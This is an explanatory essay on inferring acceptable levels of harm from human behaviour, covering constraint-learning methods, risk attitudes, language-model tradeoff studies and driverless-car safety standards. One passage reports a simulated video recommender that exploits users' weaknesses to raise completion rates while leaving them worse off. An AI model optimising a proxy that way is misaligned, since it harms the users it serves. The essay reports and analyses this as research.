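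Limited attention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes choices that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. If buyers split evenly between two child seats, the seats may be equally good, or one may be much safer in a way that few parents notice. The standard method treats both cases as a tie. Xing proves that, using choices alone, a learning system can't separate what people value from what they notice and what they pick by default.

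Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C, perhaps because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The majority chooses the better option every time, but the standard method gives each option a single score, and B's large win over C raises B's score above A's. Xing also found signs of uneven attention in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

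Two papers from the summer of 2026 examine whether a system can separate people's values from their beliefs using other kinds of choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* proves that it can, if people are rational and the data are rich enough. The system first learns what people value from their choices between certain outcomes, then learns what they believe from their choices between uncertain ones. This method is hard to apply to λ because one of the outcomes is death, and no researcher can offer people a choice between $14.2 million and certain death.

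Choices between gambles with known probabilities are the next best evidence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) found that adding such gambles makes it possible in principle to work out what people value. With realistic amounts of data, however, adding them narrowed the range of uncertainty by less than 1 percent. Better-chosen gambles might narrow it further, but the proof that enough data would reveal people's values doesn't show that anyone can collect that much.

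A system can at least report its uncertainty. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, so uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Its subjects are language models, but the method would suit drivers too. If drivers make any trip worth more than 17 cents to them, and a designer thinks it equally likely that they perceive all of the risk or only a tenth of it, the system should assign equal probability to a λ of $1.42 million and one of $14.2 million. This is less convenient than a single number, but it shows the designer the need to find out how much of the risk drivers perceive.

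### Serving the mistake

A system that mistakes irrationality for a value will also act on it. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones. Each video has five features that affect how much the user enjoys it and five tricks, such as cliffhangers, that keep people watching. The more closely a video matches the user's tastes and weaknesses, the more likely the user is to finish it.

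A system that knew both users' tastes and their weaknesses, and tried to get them to finish videos, succeeded about 77 percent of the time. Users finished only about 46 percent of the videos from a system that picked what they would enjoy most. But compared with doing something else, they gained about 3 points of value a day from the second system and lost about 2.4 from the first. Anyone who judged the two systems by what people watched would prefer the one that left users worse off. The exact numbers depend on how Gorman and Armstrong chose to score enjoyment, so they show only that completion rates and value to users can rank systems differently.

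The equivalent for risk is a travel company whose system learns that customers barely react to danger. If the system treats this as a low λ, the company will offer faster and more dangerous journeys, customers will buy them, and the sales will look like further evidence of a low λ.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning people's values directly is safer than learning their biases first and inferring their values from there. This is a problem for attempts to correct λ by measuring how people misjudge risks. A company that knows which dangers its customers underestimate can use that knowledge to protect them or to sell them products that carry those dangers.

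### Evidence that separates the explanations

Measuring perceptions is still the most direct way to separate λ from q. If drivers go whenever a trip is worth more than 17 cents, and they put the risk at 1.2 in 100 million, dividing the first figure by the second gives a λ of $14.2 million. In some of the experiments in *Who is More Bayesian*, people reported probabilities instead of making choices, and the analysis still had to allow for errors in their calculations. Reporting probabilities accurately is harder for road deaths, since people find such small risks hard to tell apart. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Survey answers help only if we assume that people try to report what they believe and act on the same belief.

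Another approach is to tell people the risk and see whether their behavior changes. If drivers who thought the risk was a tenth of its true size learn the true figure and believe it, they should stop taking trips worth less than $1.70. If they already knew the figure, their behavior should stay the same. The system has to treat any change as information, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods generally assume that a person's way of behaving stays fixed. Such a method might fit a single λ to all the trips, which would not describe the driver's behavior either before or after the disclosure.

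Whether people buy cheap protection is informative when they know the risk but have had no good way to avoid it. Suppose a device halves the danger of the 11-mile drive and costs one cent a trip. Someone who understands this and refuses has a λ below about $167,000, a far tighter limit than the $42 million implied by taking a trip worth $5. If most people buy the device, their earlier exposure to the danger is better evidence that safety was too expensive than that they cared little about it.

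An illustrative calculation with made-up probabilities shows how much each kind of evidence can add. Suppose a risk has persisted for years, and there are three equally likely explanations: people endorse the tradeoff, they don't know about the risk, or they know but are unable to change it. The risk would probably persist in all three cases. Say the probability is 0.9 if people endorse it and 0.8 under each of the other explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people endorse it becomes

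$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8} = 0.36$$

So persistence raises the probability only from 0.33 to 0.36. A system that wrongly counted 20 years of the same death rate as 20 independent pieces of evidence would raise it to 0.84. Each further year adds very little, because people who didn't know about the risk last year probably don't know about it this year either.

Suppose someone clearly tells people about the risk, and it still persists. Suppose the probability of that is 0.9 if they endorse the tradeoff, 0.2 if they hadn't known about the risk, and 0.7 if they can't change it.

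| Explanation | At the start | After the risk persists | After it also persists despite disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Unknown | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Unable to change | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

One disclosure is much more informative than years of persistence because the explanations predict different responses to it. It would have been even more informative if people had responded by reducing the risk, since the probability of endorsement would have fallen to 0.09.

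The quality of the disclosure matters too. If it was a leaflet that most people threw away, the risk might well persist among people who hadn't known about it. Raising the probability that it persists in that group from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the probability of endorsement from 0.53 to 0.44.

After a clear disclosure, the main alternative explanation to endorsement is that people are unable to change the risk. Offering a safer option at almost no cost helps test this. Suppose people still don't take it. If the probability of their refusing is 0.9 under endorsement, 0.5 if they hadn't known about the risk and 0.1 if they had been unable to change it, the probability of endorsement rises to 0.84. The careless system reached the same figure by counting years, but this time people have had the information and a real chance to choose differently.

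## Methods that read limits on harm from behaviour

The methods described so far estimate λ, the weight people give to a harm. Other methods look for a limit on harm. Engineers developed these mostly for robots and cars, because it is more natural to tell a car never to hit a pedestrian than to have it weigh hitting one against other goals. One of these methods lets a machine cause as much harm as the people it learned from, which is very close to Starr's reasoning.

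### The most reward within a harm budget

In constrained reinforcement learning, a system looks for the way of behaving, π, that earns the most reward while keeping expected harm within a budget, d:

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[\text{harm}] \le d$$

Constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, assumes that experts were already performing a task well under some limit, and infers that limit from their behaviour.

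*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hard limits, which hold every time, from soft limits, which hold on average. A robot with a soft limit of three units of energy per trip can use four on one trip if it uses two on the next, which a hard limit would rule out. A harm budget of ten road deaths a year is a soft limit, since nobody can guarantee the number in any one year.

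A limit on harm still implies a weight on harm relative to reward. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) have the system maximize reward minus λ times the harm. The system raises λ while the harm is over the limit and lowers it while the harm is under. If a delivery service's most profitable schedule causes six deaths a year and the limit is ten, λ falls to zero and the planner gives the six deaths no weight. British safety regulators would object, because they expect companies to keep reducing a tolerable risk whenever it is cheap to do so.

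Most of these methods learn which situations are harmful and leave the budget to the designer. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it very close to zero. Gaurav and colleagues fix it in advance, since counting every harm twice and doubling the budget would change nothing. But in their basic method, Kim and colleagues set the budget to the amount of harm that the experts themselves caused:

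$$d = E_{\text{experts}}[\text{harm}]$$

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

If people keep taking a longer route than they need to, there is probably something wrong with the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm that many later methods build on. For someone crossing a room, it works like this:

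1. Divide the floor into squares and assume a known goal, such as reaching the far side by a short route.
2. Work out how likely each route would be if nothing were off limits. Shorter routes are more likely, but people don't always take the shortest.
3. For each square, add up the probabilities of all the routes that cross it.
4. Set aside every square that anyone actually crossed.
5. Of the squares that remain, mark the one with the highest total as forbidden.
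6. Recalculate and repeat, until forbidding another square would hardly improve the match with people's actual routes.

Suppose the algorithm predicts that 70 percent of people will walk straight across, 15 percent will go left and 15 percent will go right, but all 16 people observed go left or right. Adding a constraint that forbids the middle route raises the probability of each person's route from 0.15 to 0.5. That makes the 16 routes together more than 200 million times as likely, so the algorithm can infer with very high confidence that something is in the way.

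Scobee and Sastry tried this with 16 volunteers. They first used walks through an empty space to learn what routes people prefer, then put an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others. It can find only limits that get in people's way. In a simulated test with 100 journeys across a nine-by-nine grid, it missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom right corner and hardly anyone would have made that move anyway.

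Step 4 is also fragile because the algorithm can learn a limit only if every demonstration respects it. One person who steps over the obstacle can remove a square from the list of candidates. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would relax this condition.

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of squares with a neural network, which made the method practical for simulated robots whose position and movement are described by over 100 numbers. In one test, a program earned reward for driving onto certain tiles of a track. Without learned limits, it moved back and forth on a single tile, much like the boat in CoastRunners. After learning from an expert that went around the track, it went around too. The learned limits also worked for two other simulated robots. Two rival methods kept those robots within the limits, but ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than ones that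 ignored the limits.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a stronger recent method. It learns from expert data how a robot moves, then simulates small changes to the experts' actions and keeps the changed actions that would have earned more reward. If the experts earned as much reward as the limit allowed, any action that would have earned more must have broken the limit, so the method trains a neural network to treat the actions it kept as forbidden.

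In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the area the method marked as unsafe and the truly unsafe area averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method scored 0.43, even though it had extra data that could include violations. On five harder robot tasks, the new method cut the time robots spent breaking hidden limits by 35 to 97 percent. In one task, the number of steps that broke the limits fell from 87.5 per 1,000 to 2.8, and the robot received about 10 percent less reward.

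These are good results, but the experts in Zhang and colleagues' tests were programs that followed a limit the researchers had chosen. The tests show that an algorithm can find an existing limit, but they can't show that a country's drivers have one in mind when their driving causes a certain number of deaths.

These methods can also learn a protective limit only if people's behaviour shows it. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers danger from videos of people, using the places they avoid and the detours they make. A film of an insulation workshop in 1950 would show workers stepping around a hot pipe but walking through asbestos dust, so their movements would not show that the dust was dangerous.

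### Too strict and too loose

Suppose well-informed people would endorse up to ten minor collisions per million miles from delivery vans. A system observes three fleets and, like Kim and colleagues' method, sets its harm budget to the level of harm it observes. The first fleet is stuck in city traffic, so driving less carefully wouldn't save time. The second fleet could go faster on the motorway, but its drivers hold back because of the risk. The third fleet's drivers look at their phones while driving.

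| Fleet | Collisions per million miles | Budget the system infers | Compared with the endorsed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 4 | 4 | 2.5 times too strict |
| Motorway | 10 | 10 | Correct |
| Careless | 25 | 25 | 2.5 times too loose |

If the firm then puts the system trained on city vans in charge of motorway deliveries, it will deliver parcels late to prevent collisions that people would accept. A system trained on the careless fleet would cause 15 collisions per million miles, a rate nobody wanted.

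*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the experts could have earned more by acting differently, they must have used up their budget. The motorway drivers could have gone faster, so their budget is ten. The city drivers had nothing to gain, so we can infer only that their budget is at least four.

The result doesn't help with the careless fleet, because it assumes that the experts obey a limit and use it well. Those drivers could also have gone faster, so the system would conclude that their budget is exactly 25. They could have had fewer collisions without delivering any later, which is the evidence of their carelessness, but a system that assumes they are experts can't take this into account. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that when the experts do badly, their method will find a limit that makes the bad behaviour look optimal.

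Similar errors appear in Zhang and colleagues' simplest test, where two simulated robots could go back no further than a true limit of −3.0. Their method put the limit at −2.98 for one robot but at −2.05 for the other, whose demonstrations fitted the mathematical conditions for an optimum less well. The earlier method put it at −1.23 for the first robot, much too strict, and at −3.99 for the second, too loose.

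The choice of statistic also matters. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) tried to infer how much risk experts tolerate. For each dangerous state, their algorithm normally sets the limit at the highest chance of entering it that any expert took. Suppose that, of 1,000 commuters, 900 have a 1 in 10 million risk of dying on a trip, 99 have a risk of 2 in 10 million, and one, who is drunk, has a risk of 100 in 10 million. The average risk is about 1.2 in 10 million, but a limit based on the highest risk would be about 83 times that.

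More data makes this worse, since a maximum can't fall as the system observes more people. McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated journeys, and it recovered the forbidden squares. But they had fixed the risk limit at 0.25 for every square, so the test didn't check whether the algorithm can infer how much risk people tolerate.

Kim and colleagues were more worried about limits that are too strict. A robot that has only watched people make toast may conclude that opening the dishwasher is forbidden, because nobody did it. They suggest watching people do many different tasks in the same kitchen, so that anything nobody does, such as breaking plates, is more likely to be unsafe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) still treat states that no expert visited as probably unsafe,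 but they give credit to actions that lead back to safe states, which should keep a robot from becoming too cautious.

Observing experts on many tasks can identify a limit exactly, but only under demanding conditions. In a world with ten situations and two actions in each, Kim and colleagues' result requires 20 experts who behave in sufficiently different ways, and the limit must constrain every one of them. They call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems. For their basic method, they prove that, with enough training, the system can earn at least as much reward as the experts and cause essentially no more harm. This is reassuring if the experts are good surgeons, but a system that learned from American drivers in 2025 could still cause 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, as those drivers did.

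These methods generally assume that the system knows what the experts were trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they do so because different combinations of goals and limits can produce the same behaviour.

The system also needs accurate information about what else people could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that a robot becomes too confident about what people want if it overestimates their options, and stays too unsure if it underestimates those options. A system that assumes every logger could have taken an equally good office job would be too confident that loggers don't mind danger. According to *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), when a clumsy control device limits what skilled operators can do, standard methods mistake those limits for part of the operators' goals.

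*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that sorts experts with different goals into groups with similar ones, then looks for limits that all the groups share. This could separate a speed limit from individual drivers' impatience. But a shared limit need not reflect a shared value, since a law or a shared misconception can produce the same limit.

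Finally, the learned limit may depend on the vehicle the experts drove. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint learning at best recovers the situations in which a crash has become unavoidable, not just the crash itself. Suppose a car on a narrow road is heading for a fallen tree at 20 metres a second. If it can slow by 8 metres a second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a system would learn to keep at least that far away at that speed. A loaded van at the same speed that slows by only 5 metres a second every second needs 40 metres. At 30 metres from the tree, the limit learned from the car would class the van as safe when it was already certain to crash.

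### The unbroken vase and the broken handrail

A system can also try to learn from the results of people's behaviour without watching them. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase, but someone has lived in the room and would probably have knocked the vase over by now if they didn't care about it.

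The robot considers each thing the person might want, simulates how they would have acted before it arrived, and asks how likely each possibility is to lead to the room it sees. With made-up numbers, suppose the vase would still be intact with probability 0.95 if the person cared about it and 0.1 if they didn't. If both possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the person cares is

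$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.1} = 0.90$$

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The robot learned to walk around the vase, and in another test it inferred from a basket of apples that the person wanted apples picked. When the vase was out of the person's way, the robot learned almost nothing, because the vase would have survived whether or not anyone cared about it. The robot was right to learn little from uninformative evidence, but this left the vase unprotected.

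Now suppose the robot finds a broken handrail on the stairs. If it assumes that the residents could easily have repaired it, the rail might still be broken with probability 0.95 if they don't mind and 0.05 if they do. The robot would then be 95 percent sure that they don't mind. But if they are tenants whose landlord ignores complaints, the rail might still be broken with probability 0.8 even if they hate it, and the probability that they don't mind is only

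$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.8} = 0.54$$

The rail is equally broken in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the robot believes about the residents' power to fix it.

Shah and colleagues mention a related limit. The air contains oxygen without anyone's effort, so the method wouldn't learn that people want it to. The method also requires a model of how the world works and a figure for how long people have been acting on it. Both are much easier to specify for one person in one room than for a road network that millions of people have been changing for a century.

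### Fitting an attitude to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two bets on a coin. In the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both bets are worth 4.5 on average, even if the amounts measure how much the person values each outcome. But hardly anyone would regard the two bets as equally good.

Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's attitude to risk along with their goals. One simple way to describe a cautious person is to say that they value a bet at the average of its worst outcomes. Someone who considers only the worse half of the outcomes values the first bet at −1 and the second at about −1 million.

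*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier attempts to match an expert's risk of very bad outcomes. In one, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) studied ten people playing a simulated driving game. Their method identified driving styles ranging from highly cautious to indifferent to risk, and it described the players' behaviour more accurately than a model that assumed they were all indifferent to risk.

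Such a method could recognise Kate's choice of the mediocre restaurant as caution. For λ, however, adding an attitude to risk also adds an unknown. Suppose someone judges a trip by the worst share α of its outcomes, and sees a probability q of dying that is smaller than α. They go if

$$b > \frac{\lambda q}{\alpha}$$

where b is the trip's benefit. A person who considers all outcomes (α = 1) and has a λ of $14.2 million will take exactly the same trips as one who considers only the worst fifth (α = 0.2) and has a λ of $2.84 million. So will someone who considers all outcomes and has the lower λ, but thinks that death is five times as likely.

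To separate the three, a researcher could tell people the odds of some bets on money or time, work out α from their choices, and assume that the same α applies to the risk of death. That assumption is doubtful, since someone can be comfortable gambling with money and still be afraid of flying. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that different ways of measuring a person's attitude to risk give inconsistent results.

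Brown and colleagues' own method deals with the risk of misunderstanding what people want. In about five minutes on a laptop, it can generate 100,000 goals that might explain people's rankings of several attempts at a video game. A designer can then check how badly a plan would do under the less favourable goals. For deliveries, the designer would test a plan with λ at $1.42 million and again at $14.2 million, and be wary if it looks good only at the lower value.

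### Tradeoffs in language models

Developers of language models don't usually program a harm budget or a value for λ. The models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, and researchers find out afterwards what tradeoffs the models make, usually by asking them to choose between outcomes. If a model is as likely to choose saving 10 people in one country as saving 15 in another, its answers imply that it values a life in the first country 1.5 times as much as a life in the second.

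In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as it would be for someone indifferent to risk. In its choices, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

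This order doesn't seem to match what people do or what they say. People in rich countries generally pay more to reduce their risk of death because they can afford to, so a system that learned λ from spending would tend to rank American lives highest. Most people, if asked directly, would presumably say that a life is worth the same everywhere. The model may have picked up the order from its ratings or from patterns in its training text, but its answers don't show which.

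The order may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in a question's format can greatly change the values that language models seem to have. People's answers to the surveys of risk also depended on how the questions were asked.

Ratings probably make models more cautious than people are in their own lives. Someone comparing two answers about whether to drive home in heavy snow can prefer the one that advises waiting until morning without having to spend the night in an airport. Like respondents to the questionnaire on skiing, raters give up nothing by asking for more safety. Ratings are therefore closer to expressed preferences than to revealed ones, even though raters make real choices between answers.

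A model's answers also may not predict what it will do. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people's hypothetical choices poorly predict their actual ones. The same may be true of a model that chooses between hypothetical lives in a questionnaire and later schedules real delivery vans. A more useful test would put the model in charge of a simulated delivery fleet, vary how much time the fleet saves for each extra death, and record when the model stops accepting more deaths.

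## Whether limits set for human activities carry over to AI systems

According to step 7 of the argument, the tradeoff people make between harm and benefit also applies to what AI systems do. Even if a designer knew exactly how many road deaths Americans would endorse in return for getting around, the designer would still have to decide whether the same number is right when a machine is driving. Driverless cars are a good first case because they do the same job as human drivers on the same streets, and accident records exist for both.

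### As safe as a human driver

The simplest proposal is to let a machine drive once it causes no more harm per mile than people do. The argument is that any machine safer than people saves lives immediately. If driverless cars were half as deadly as the average American driver in 2025 and replaced a billion miles of human driving, five or six fewer people would die. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metro areas, cites a RAND Corporation study on this point. In the study's model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

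The proposal doesn't specify which human drivers the machine has to match. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers. This standard is stricter than the average for all drivers, because careful and competent drivers don't drive drunk or look at their phones. It is also based on how people ought to drive rather than how they actually drive.

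The British standard is hard to turn into a number, though. Police may know how many crashes involved drunk drivers, but as Waymo points out, nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober drivers without also knowing how many miles people drive drunk.

The benchmark also depends on the city. On the kinds of streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving system with three per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but much more dangerous than those in Phoenix. If each city set its limit for self-driving systems at its current human crash rate, San Franciscans would get less protection than Phoenix residents because their streets are already more dangerous.

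A limit set for human drivers can also be far too loose for a machine that drives more safely. Suppose the same-day delivery service used driverless vans that killed 82 percent fewer people per mile than human drivers. Over its 910 million miles a year, the vans would cause about two deaths instead of ten. Under a harm budget of ten deaths a year, the company could drive more than five times as far or switch to cheaper, less safe software, although British regulators would object.

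### How much safer people want machines to be

Many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human-driven cars, not just as safe. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Some judged whether various frequencies of traffic deaths were acceptable for human-driven cars, and the others judged the same frequencies for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that the two groups were equally willing to accept and found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

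This factor depends partly on how much attention people pay to the numbers. In the kind of model that Liu and colleagues used, acceptance falls by a fixed amount each time the risk rises tenfold. If that amount is *b* percentage points for both kinds of car, and self-driving cars are *g* points less popular at the same level of risk, then people will find them equally acceptable when they are safer by a factor of

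$$10^{g/b}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that self-driving cars are 13 points less popular than human-driven cars at the same level of risk. If acceptance falls by 20 points for each tenfold rise in risk, self-driving cars have to be about 4.5 times as safe to be equally accepted. If it falls by 40 points, they have to be only about twice as safe, and if it falls by 10 points, about 20 times as safe. People who barely react to the death rate therefore seem to demand enormous improvements in it, even if they only mildly dislike self-driving cars.

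British surveys suggest that much smaller safety improvements can persuade people to use driverless cars. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that only 3.7 percent of respondents would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share was 36.8 percent if the car was equally safe, 56.5 percent if slightly safer, and about three in four if much safer. A government could therefore require "slightly safer" cars to win over a majority or "much safer" cars to win over three-quarters of the public, but the survey results don't establish which share it should aim for.

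In a second survey, from February 2025, DG Cities asked about allowing driverless cars onto British roads generally. Support almost doubled if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent rather than leave them unchanged. A 10 percent cut makes the roads only 1.1 times as safe, far less than four or five times.

How people feel about automated vehicles may not follow the vehicles' accident records. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains between 2019 and 2025 but less comfortable with robotaxis. Robotaxis were building up a good safety record during the same period.

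### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company's analysis found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

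Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which counted crashes differently and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

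The record is too short to measure deaths separately. At the 2025 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so even a record with no deaths would be only moderately strong evidence that the fleet was less deadly.

Waymo's cars have an injury rate 82 percent lower than that of human drivers. This makes them 5.6 times as safe for injuries, which already exceeds the standard that Liu and colleagues found. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, although we might expect regulators and the public to be satisfied if that standard were the real limit.

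Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May because its cars kept driving into roadworks. In June it reported more than a dozen such cases to the federal government, and it later resumed the rides. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

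*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a DMV statement that referred to "recurring incursions" into construction zones and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides in every other state too.

The ban is consistent with the 82 percent figure because Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets. The company left out freeways because its cars hadn't driven enough miles on them. Waymo also says the analysis isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides whether its cars are safe enough through a separate process before each release.

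The same gap weakens an argument for expanding quickly. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. That is a good reason to put more of these cars on city streets, but it doesn't show that they can safely drive past roadworks at 65 miles an hour, just as a drug's success against one disease doesn't show that it works against another.

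### Bias or relevant differences

Plenty of people drive into roadworks, and California doesn't ban human drivers from its freeways. Treating Waymo more strictly need not be the usual double standard for old and new technologies, because all of its cars run much the same software and so, in an important sense, have the same driver. If one person drove into closed lanes more than a dozen times, had some lessons and then did it again, the state would probably take away that person's licence.

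Shared software also changes the pattern of harm. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after the November incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Suppose each car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person in a given year. If the crashes were independent, the fleet would kill four or five people in a typical year. If all the crashes came from the same hidden flaw, the fleet would probably kill nobody for centuries and then kill 4,488 people at once.

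A harm budget can't distinguish independent crashes from a flaw shared by every car when the expected number of deaths is the same. One reason to be stricter about the shared flaw is that people dread accidents that kill many at once. There is also a practical reason: engineers can investigate the first few independent crashes and prevent the rest, but with a shared flaw, a spotless record would reveal almost nothing about the danger. However, one update to shared software can fix every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

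Relying on past records is a problem even when a system has no hidden flaw. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record were driven by earlier versions. Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer" for companies to expand.

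Accountability also differs. Human drivers who speed through roadworks can die, lose their licences or go to prison, and the accident rate that society tolerates reflects these incentives. Companies face different incentives. California now lets police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, but in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He also sees some merit in the view that simply keeping count of citations will motivate companies to improve.

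Regulators also need to trust what a company tells them. In 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could not have answered that charge by pointing to a low crash rate, because regulators get much of their evidence about crashes from companies.

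The lack of consent is a weaker reason for treating machines more strictly. Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with either human drivers or Waymo's cars. Waymo found 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so concern for the people who had no say is a reason to want more of these cars. Consent matters more when a machine moves the risk onto new people. Road workers inside a closed lane, for example, rely on drivers staying out of it, and a fleet that is safer on average could still put them in more danger.

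California's ban therefore seems easier to justify than a general rule that machines must be four or five times as safe as people. The DMV identified a particular fault that one round of corrections had failed to fix, and it let the cars keep driving on the streets where they have a good record. A general rule would also ban a machine that was three times as safe as people and had no known fault, so more people would die.

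### A proxy or a tool

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as booking travel or managing savings, with little supervision. Its designer could make it copy that user's attitude to risk instead of a whole society's. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such an agent a proxy. A proxy for Nate, who is willing to take risks, would try the exciting restaurant, while a proxy for Kate, who is more cautious, would book the mediocre one. The alternative is an "off-the-shelf tool", where the developer sets or tightly limits the agent's attitude to risk so that it gets good results.

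Personal assistants mostly settle with their clients how they will act, while lawyers also have to follow their profession's standards, whatever the client prefers. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the right arrangement depends on factors such as how much is at stake, how voluntary the relationship is and how it affects outsiders. By these criteria, an agent that books restaurants can safely be a proxy for its user, but an agent that drives a car shouldn't copy a reckless owner, because other people would bear much of the risk.

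Small risks to outsiders also add up across users, as they did across delivery trips, and only the developer would be able to see the total. If 10 million people had agents that copied their habit of ignoring very unlikely outcomes, and each agent took a 1 in a million chance of killing a stranger, about ten strangers would die.

It may also be unclear who is to blame for those deaths. The users didn't choose the particular actions, and the developer can say it only copied the users. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could create "responsibility gaps" of this kind, in which nobody can be held accountable. They also argue that developers have legal, reputational and moral reasons of their own to care how much risk their agents take.

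A proxy also needs accurate information about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways a system could use this information: imitating the user's past behaviour, following a description in words, and building a model of the user's preferences from choices. Economists have several standard experiments for the last approach. In one, people go down a list of choices between a gamble and a sure payment that grows with each row. Someone who prefers a coin flip for $100 to a certain $35, but not to a certain $40, is fairly cautious, because the coin flip is worth $50 on average. In others, people choose between the gambles in many random pairs, or pick one gamble from a list that runs from safe to risky.

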